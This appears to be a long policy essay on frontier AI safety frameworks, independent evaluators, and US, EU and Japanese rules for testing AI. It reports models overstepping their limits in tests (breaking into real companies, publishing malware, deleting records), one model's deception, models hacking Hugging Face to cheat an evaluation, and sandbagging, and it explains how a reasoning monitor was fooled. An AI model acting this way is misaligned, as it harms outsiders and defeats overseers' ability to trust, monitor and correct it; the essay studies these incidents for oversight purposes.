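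| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because its own use of the model could be dangerous.

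OpenAI starts with automated tests that it can repeat often. It can then order slower "deep dives", which may include laboratory studies or red teaming by specialists. Staff write up the results in a capabilities report. If the model has reached a threshold, they also write a safeguards report with evidence that the protections work.

Red teaming matters most for the safeguards report. The safety of a model that can help make a weapon depends on its refusals and filters, so testers try to get past them. OpenAI suggests measuring, among other things, how often attackers succeed relative to the resources they use. This resembles Microsoft's goal of making an attack take more resources than it is worth, though OpenAI doesn't attribute the idea to Microsoft.

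OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, judges whether the residual risk is low enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI publishes a summary of its tests and reasoning when it releases a model.

In 2026, OpenAI applied its highest cybersecurity threshold for the first time. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its coming Astra model. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back a large training run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

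In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations got the model first, that ordinary customers were to get it within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. OpenAI had internal and outside testers try to jailbreak the model, fixed the weaknesses they found, and concluded that it was much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

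Even the highest threshold allows release, but only with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI decides when they are strong enough. OpenAI did act while it was still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold, which seems right because a test that finds nothing can prove little about rare abilities.

### Anthropic's move to risk reports

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, worked in much the same way. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that each capability level required a matching set of protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level.

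Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made red teaming part of the standard for its more dangerous models. Testers had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what other available tools offered. The standard therefore covers uplift as well as attack success, while Microsoft's five case studies don't cover uplift. The requirement had been in the policy since October 2024, so it can't have come from Microsoft's paper, and Anthropic was already red-teaming its own models before then.

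In February 2026, Anthropic replaced much of this with version 3.0. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), contains recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for improving Anthropic's own safety work, and rules for outside review and regular risk reports. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but its assessments now mainly produce a written argument about how much risk its models pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report, and Anthropic publishes it with redactions.

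The second report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the models Anthropic had on July 15, including one it used only internally. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also got worse, after Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters it had overlooked for eleven months. Red teaming can test how well a filter works, but someone also has to check that the filter is running.

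### The argument for "low"

Misalignment means that a model acts in ways its developer doesn't want. In this threat model, the harm comes from the AI model itself rather than an outside attacker. For example, the model might do slightly worse work than it could on many safety research tasks, which Anthropic calls "diffuse sandbagging".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims. The worst possibility is that a model is severely misaligned in every setting and nobody knows. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that such hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe anyway. The other claims cover misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, that appears only in certain situations, or that somebody has deliberately built in. They also cover whether the list of threats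 is complete.

For the worst possibility, a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong together:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(A)\;P(M \mid A)\;P(F \mid A, M)$$

Here $A$ means that the model can do serious damage covertly, $M$ that it is misaligned and $F$ that the safeguards fail. Anthropic doesn't give these probabilities as numbers, but if each were one in ten, the result would be one in 1,000. If models improve until $P(A)$ is close to 1, the result rises to about one in 100, even if alignment and safeguards stay the same. It could rise further, since a more capable model would probably also be better at hiding misalignment and evading monitors.

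Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. In the formula, they were relying on $P(A)$, the factor likely to get worse with each new model.

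Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic uses four kinds of evidence to conclude that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely", though it thinks that two of them, taken alone, make it only "somewhat unlikely". Combining weak evidence is reasonable if the different kinds would fail for different reasons. But a model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in every test, so several kinds of evidence could be wrong together. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

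METR has reached similar verdicts on another part of Anthropic's reports, on AI that automates research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from such AI had been very low in February but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July 15.

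### Tests that reached real companies

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what happened.

In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the model could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the tests. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as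 its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

Anthropic first thought these were mostly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. The models misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

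In a simulation of the same situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, which was true here, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

These incidents also show that a test can cause harm. The testers had removed the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard when measuring what a model can do. That left isolation from the internet as the main protection for everyone outside the test. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if that isolation had worked.

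A dangerous-capability test therefore needs its own small risk assessment, covering whom the model could reach, who is watching and how they would stop it. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found the first three incidents only by searching roughly 141,000 records afterwards, and that search missed the fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

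Monitoring has to happen while the test is running, and it has to work even when the model has reasoned its way to a false conclusion. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records, those that can block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion that nothing was real. In the formula's terms, the same faulty reasoning made the model's behaviour worse and the safeguard more likely to fail.

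Anthropic concedes that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution. It has now added one, and METR is conducting its own investigation.

Other testers have had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Meta reported a model had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

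### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was meant to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On September 28, the company confirmed it would not release the model.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Both problems matter more when a model works alone, because nobody is reading each step.

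The Preparedness Framework doesn't fully explain this decision, because deception isn't one of its three tracked abilities and none of the thresholds in the table directly measures it. OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements over the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, and had introduced an evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. The public statement didn't include the failure rate or the passing threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

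Still, OpenAI withheld a model because of its test results, which Feffer and colleagues didn't find a developer doing in any of the six exercises they studied. The evidence came from alignment tests, which examine what a model does when given a task, whereas red teams usually examine what an attacker can make it do. A company that relied only on jailbreak tests could have missed the problem, since the model misbehaved without being tricked. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

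### Reviewers with company laptops

Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked with what a company chose to send them, and often needed its permission to publish. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that outsiders can examine the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic thinks such evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially.

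Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

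OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently.

The terms have varied a good deal within one year, even for METR:

| Work in 2026 | What the reviewers could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approve or refuse the published text |
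| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact (it did neither) |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive private data | Redact, though METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded work at OpenAI, from November | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing.

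This is probably better than a less informed review that anyone can read in full. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders also can't repeat an analysis of data they can't see. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Changing the limits

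Critics object that these companies write their own limits, judge for themselves whether a model has reached them, and can loosen them when they become inconvenient. Both companies have given critics some evidence for this. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's 2025 revision reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a more basic objection, that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

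Anthropic went further. It described version 2.2 of its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complains that in version 3 the company abandoned its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally. The August risk report also records that Anthropic had changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report.

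The companies have answers to these criticisms. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised that before making such an adjustment it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had passed a threshold, and that one company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements alone. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin that the changes were necessary for flexibility, and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict filters against biological misuse.

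Anthropic's point about measurement is strong, since a promise to stop at a line means little if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But a fixed commitment is most useful when stopping is expensive, because that is when a company with flexible rules has the strongest reason to reinterpret them.

Discretion makes the outcome hard to predict, but it didn't always lead to weaker rules in 2026. OpenAI raised its requirements that year and then withheld a model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work over safety concerns in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough to continue.

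### From company policy to state law

Three US states have made parts of these policies compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

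New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

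GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for both the California and New York laws. The evidence that governments drew on industry is therefore stronger here than for NIST's advice on red teaming, although the states took the idea of a published risk policy rather than a method of attack. The laws mostly let developers choose their own thresholds, but a developer that ignores its own published rules can now face a penalty.

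That gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that has legal force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets California's law and the European Union's code of practice. The new framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Calvin complains that it is weaker than the company's main policy and contains no binding commitments on internal use of its models. Amodei defends this document, too, on grounds of flexibility. If Calvin is right, the omission matters because Anthropic, in its own risk report, treats internal use as a more likely source of catastrophic misalignment than use by customers.

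## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, directly requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce risk, whereas the US state laws hold a developer to a safety framework that it writes itself. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how a company can comply with the Act.

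### Article 55 and systemic risk

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, the company must evaluate its model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, an explanatory paragraph in the Act, adds that companies should evaluate their models especially before the first release, and that the testers can be internal or independent.

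The legal definition of systemic risk has three parts. The risk must be specific to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on the model.

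This leaves out a lot of what Microsoft's red team worries about, such as a small model that summarises patient records in a hospital. Other parts of the Act regulate AI systems according to their use.

Article 55 doesn't explain how to carry out these duties. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten commitments. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), but the chapter notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

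### A cyber risk from start to finish

The company first writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it will do its assessments, much like the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. During development, it runs lighter tests at points set in advance, for example each time training has used a certain amount of computing power. It must complete a full assessment before releasing the model.

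That assessment starts with identifying risks. The company compiles its own list, drawing on examples that range from discrimination to major accidents, and decides which of them are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four risks that the chapter specifies:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Help with attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials |
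| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model reliably |
| Cyber offence | Help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do |

An example with invented figures shows how the steps work for cyber offence. A developer is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws. The developer first writes scenarios, such as a criminal group with little technical skill using the model to shut down hospital networks for ransom.

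It then gathers the model-independent information it needs to judge uplift, such as records of past ransomware attacks, interviews with security specialists and a survey of what rival models can do.

Next, the developer evaluates the model by having it attack 20 simulated company networks. The model takes over six of them, or 30 percent. The chapter also requires open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and abilities.

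The developer uses all this to build a risk model that traces the steps from the criminal's first prompt to the hospital's closure. Samwald and colleagues say this is often called threat modelling, but they avoid the term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Unlike Microsoft's red team, they don't list the elements such a model should contain.

The developer then has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either with a single word such as "moderate" or with numbers. If it puts the chance of a major hospital attack at 1 to 5 percent a year and the damage at €100 million to €1 billion, the expected loss is between €1 million and €50 million a year. A range that wide could support almost any decision, so the decision depends heavily on the acceptance criteria.

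For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Suppose the developer sets its next tier at a 40 percent success rate at taking over test networks. The model scored below that, but the chapter also requires a safety margin, of unspecified size, to allow for weak tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. With only 20 networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from about 12 to 54 percent, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the tier. The developer should test on more networks or act as if the model had reached the tier.

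A company may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This developer might filter out requests for attack code and give the model's full abilities only to vetted security firms. The safeguards have to withstand jailbreaks, which a red team is well suited to test.

The chapter also requires the developer to protect the model against theft, including by outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This duty doesn't apply if a more capable model is already available for anyone to download.

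By the time it releases a model, the developer has to give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. The report also has to include a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If the developer had graded one output in ten wrongly, there would be a 59 percent chance ($0.9^5$) that five samples included none of the errors. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

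After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and normally updates the report every six months if the model is among its most capable. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
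| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 incident until August, so a five-day deadline does little to ensure prompt reporting if companies aren't looking for incidents.

A real case from July 2026 would be harder to classify than the ransomware scenario. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. The chapter describes cyber offence mainly as help for malicious people, but nobody had asked for this attack, so it belongs at least partly under loss of control.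 An assessor who had considered the two risks separately could easily have missed it.

The chapter calls for sandboxes, or isolated environments, around models as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company. It contains no specific provision for protecting outsiders from a test, so a company would have to infer that requirement from the general duty to keep the risks of development acceptable.

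### What counts as a proper evaluation

Samwald and colleagues mention red teaming only twice, once as an example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies, and once as a way to check the security of a company's networks and buildings. The law requires adversarial testing, but companies can largely choose its form.

The chapter sets much stricter requirements for effort. Casual tests often miss some of a model's abilities, so testers must draw them out with the best available methods, such as further training, better prompts, more computing time and extra tools. Testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. They must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, as GPT-6 Astra later did on some safety research.

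Testers also have to give the model the tools and surrounding software that its users are likely to give it. This partly matches Microsoft's advice to test whole products, although the chapter covers only models. Such testing would probably reveal that a model becomes dangerous once it can run code, but probably not that one customer's product contains an outdated video component.

Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. Suggested qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Where appropriate, teams should have access to the model's raw reasoning, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough computing power, and engineers who can spot a software bug or a refusal that makes the model look less capable than it is.

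Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That rules out the afternoon of crowd testing that worried Feffer and colleagues, but 20 days is not much time to evaluate a new kind of risk. The chapter also calls for large enough samples, repeated runs and checks on human graders, again without giving numbers.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that was on sale before July 2025 and may never have gone through the code's assessment. This option is of limited use to the leading developers, because their newest models are far more capable than anything from that time.

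The other exception is for a company that looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. The company then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain the lack of evaluators in its Model Report. The exception is reasonable because few organisations can do this work, but a company that offered unattractive terms could also qualify.

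The rules on access after release are stronger. A company must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker rights in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

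### What the drafters took from companies

Nine independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired or co-chaired the three working groups behind the chapter. Companies had several ways to influence them. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) invited written comments from participants and observers in the drafting process by 15 January 2025. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) included a commitment to draw on a survey, the working groups and workshops for providers. The workshops gave the companies that would have to follow the code their own way to contribute, which is better evidence of joint development than anything in the record of NIST's generative AI profile.

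It is harder to connect a particular change with a particular company. The preface to the third draft credits "stakeholders" as a group. For example, the second draft contained key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a company had met each measure, and the final chapter has none. Companies had an obvious interest in dropping them, but so did anyone who wanted a shorter text.

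In early July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to delay the Act's main obligations by two years. The obligations for general-purpose models took effect on schedule that August.

The chapter cites no published red-team experience. The only outside report it names is one by RAND on protecting models from theft. The drafters had time to use Microsoft's eight lessons, which came out in the same month that comments on the second draft were due, and Microsoft could have given the same advice in a workshop, but nothing in the chapter shows that either happened.

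The code resembles company practice in many respects. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the third draft's safety measures with those that leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. Companies were revising their policies while the code was being drafted, so each may have influenced the other. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that the code's rules on who manages risk inside a company also reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries.

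The code draws on industry most clearly in its glossary. Samwald and colleagues define "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk at a given time. They define "state of the art" as the research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and the code requires state-of-the-art evaluations. If companies adopted one of Microsoft's methods as standard, it would become part of best practice without anyone rewriting the code. If all companies tested poorly, the standard for best practice would stay low, although the state of the art also depends on outside researchers.

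### Signatures and the first requests

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta has not signed. Well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the Commission's list. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55 and demonstrate its compliance in some other way.

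The obligations began on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and ordering a company to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

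The AI Office is small for this job. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

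In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews report (*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

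*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The models did the damage during tests, before or apart from any sale. Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, which seems to favour the Commission. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even a model its developer never releases to the public. If that reading fails, the EU would have little say over the stage at which the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened.

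### Too loose or too heavy

Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Trump administration has attacked the EU's digital rules more broadly. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares.

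Others fear that the rules will not be enforced. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil-society groups sent the Commission a letter urging it to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its few staff on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

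The text gives these critics some reason for concern. A company chooses its own tiers and safety margin and judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable, as it would under NIST's voluntary framework. But under the code it has to justify those choices to a regulator that can test the model and impose a fine. How much this requirement matters depends on whether the regulator ever rejects a justification, and by early December 2026 it had not publicly done so.

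The largest developers have less reason to complain about cost, because they already did some version of most of this work and a month of testing by qualified staff costs little compared with training a frontier model. Because small companies have a stronger case, the code allows them shorter reports and offers them help from the AI Office.

Kaplan's point about uncertainty is harder to dismiss. Like the opposite complaint, it arises because the chapter requires "appropriate" tiers, margins and safeguards almost throughout, which lets a lenient company do too little and leaves a careful one unsure whether it has done enough. More exact numbers would help both, but a fixed limit would run into the same measurement problems as a common pass mark for NIST's framework. If the AI Office opens its first cases, it will have to decide at least whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's precautions during testing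 were appropriate, which will give other developers an example to compare themselves with.

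## Japan and Singapore: official guides to testing AI applications

The EU's code applies to the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Far more organisations buy or download someone else's model and build it into a customer chatbot or an internal search tool. They have to judge the risk of a product whose main component they often can't inspect.

Japan and Singapore have each written guidance for these organisations. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) explains how to run a red-team exercise. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), explains how to test applications built on language models.

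### Fifteen steps

The Japan AI Safety Institute published the first version of its guide in September 2024. The March 2025 revision is the newest on the guide's web page, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). The guide is for companies that develop or provide AI systems. According to the institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイドのご紹介* (2025), a provider is any business that puts AI into an app, a product, an existing system or a business process, whether for customers or its own staff.

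In the table, the system manager is the person responsible for developing or providing the product.

| Step | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose the exercise and form the red team | System manager or security department, with executives' approval |
| 2 | Find money, people and tools, and hire outsiders if necessary | System manager |
| 3 | Study the system and plan the exercise | Red team |
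| 4 | Arrange access and warn everyone affected | Red team and system manager |
| 5 | Agree whom to call and when to stop | Red team |
| 6 | Write risk scenarios | Attack planner, with specialists and managers |
| 7 | Turn them into attack scenarios | Attack planner |
| 8 | Carry out the attacks | Attack planner |
| 9 | Keep records | Red team |
| 10 | Have temporary accounts closed and defences restored | Red team |
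| 11 | Analyse the results | Attack planner |
| 12 | Report the results and have others check the facts | Attack planner |
| 13 | Write a final report on the business impact | System manager |
| 14 | Plan and make repairs | System manager, with executives' approval |
| 15 | Check the repairs and attack again if necessary | System manager's team |

The attack planner must know both AI and ordinary computer security, and be independent of the system manager. The team should also include specialists in the product's field, such as a pharmacist or a lawyer for a medical product. A company without suitable staff can hire an outside attack planner. The guide recommends a contract that covers confidentiality, bans subcontracting and settles who is liable if something breaks.

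In step 3, the team decides how much the testers may know about the system and where they will attack it. A company that rents a commercial model can usually test it only from the outside, and the supplier may limit the number of queries. Attacking the live product is the most realistic option, but it could slow the product down for customers, or do lasting damage if the product learns from what users type.

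Steps 4 and 5 help stop the test itself from causing harm. The team warns the operators of any other system that the attacks might affect. It also prepares for a real attack that comes while staff are ignoring alarms. These steps are more specific than anything in the EU code about protecting outsiders from a test.

### From a diagram to an attack

The attack planner starts step 6 with a system diagram that shows what the model receives, what it can look up and where its output goes. The planner lists the information that needs protection and decides how strict the product has to be on each of seven aspects of safety, including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security.

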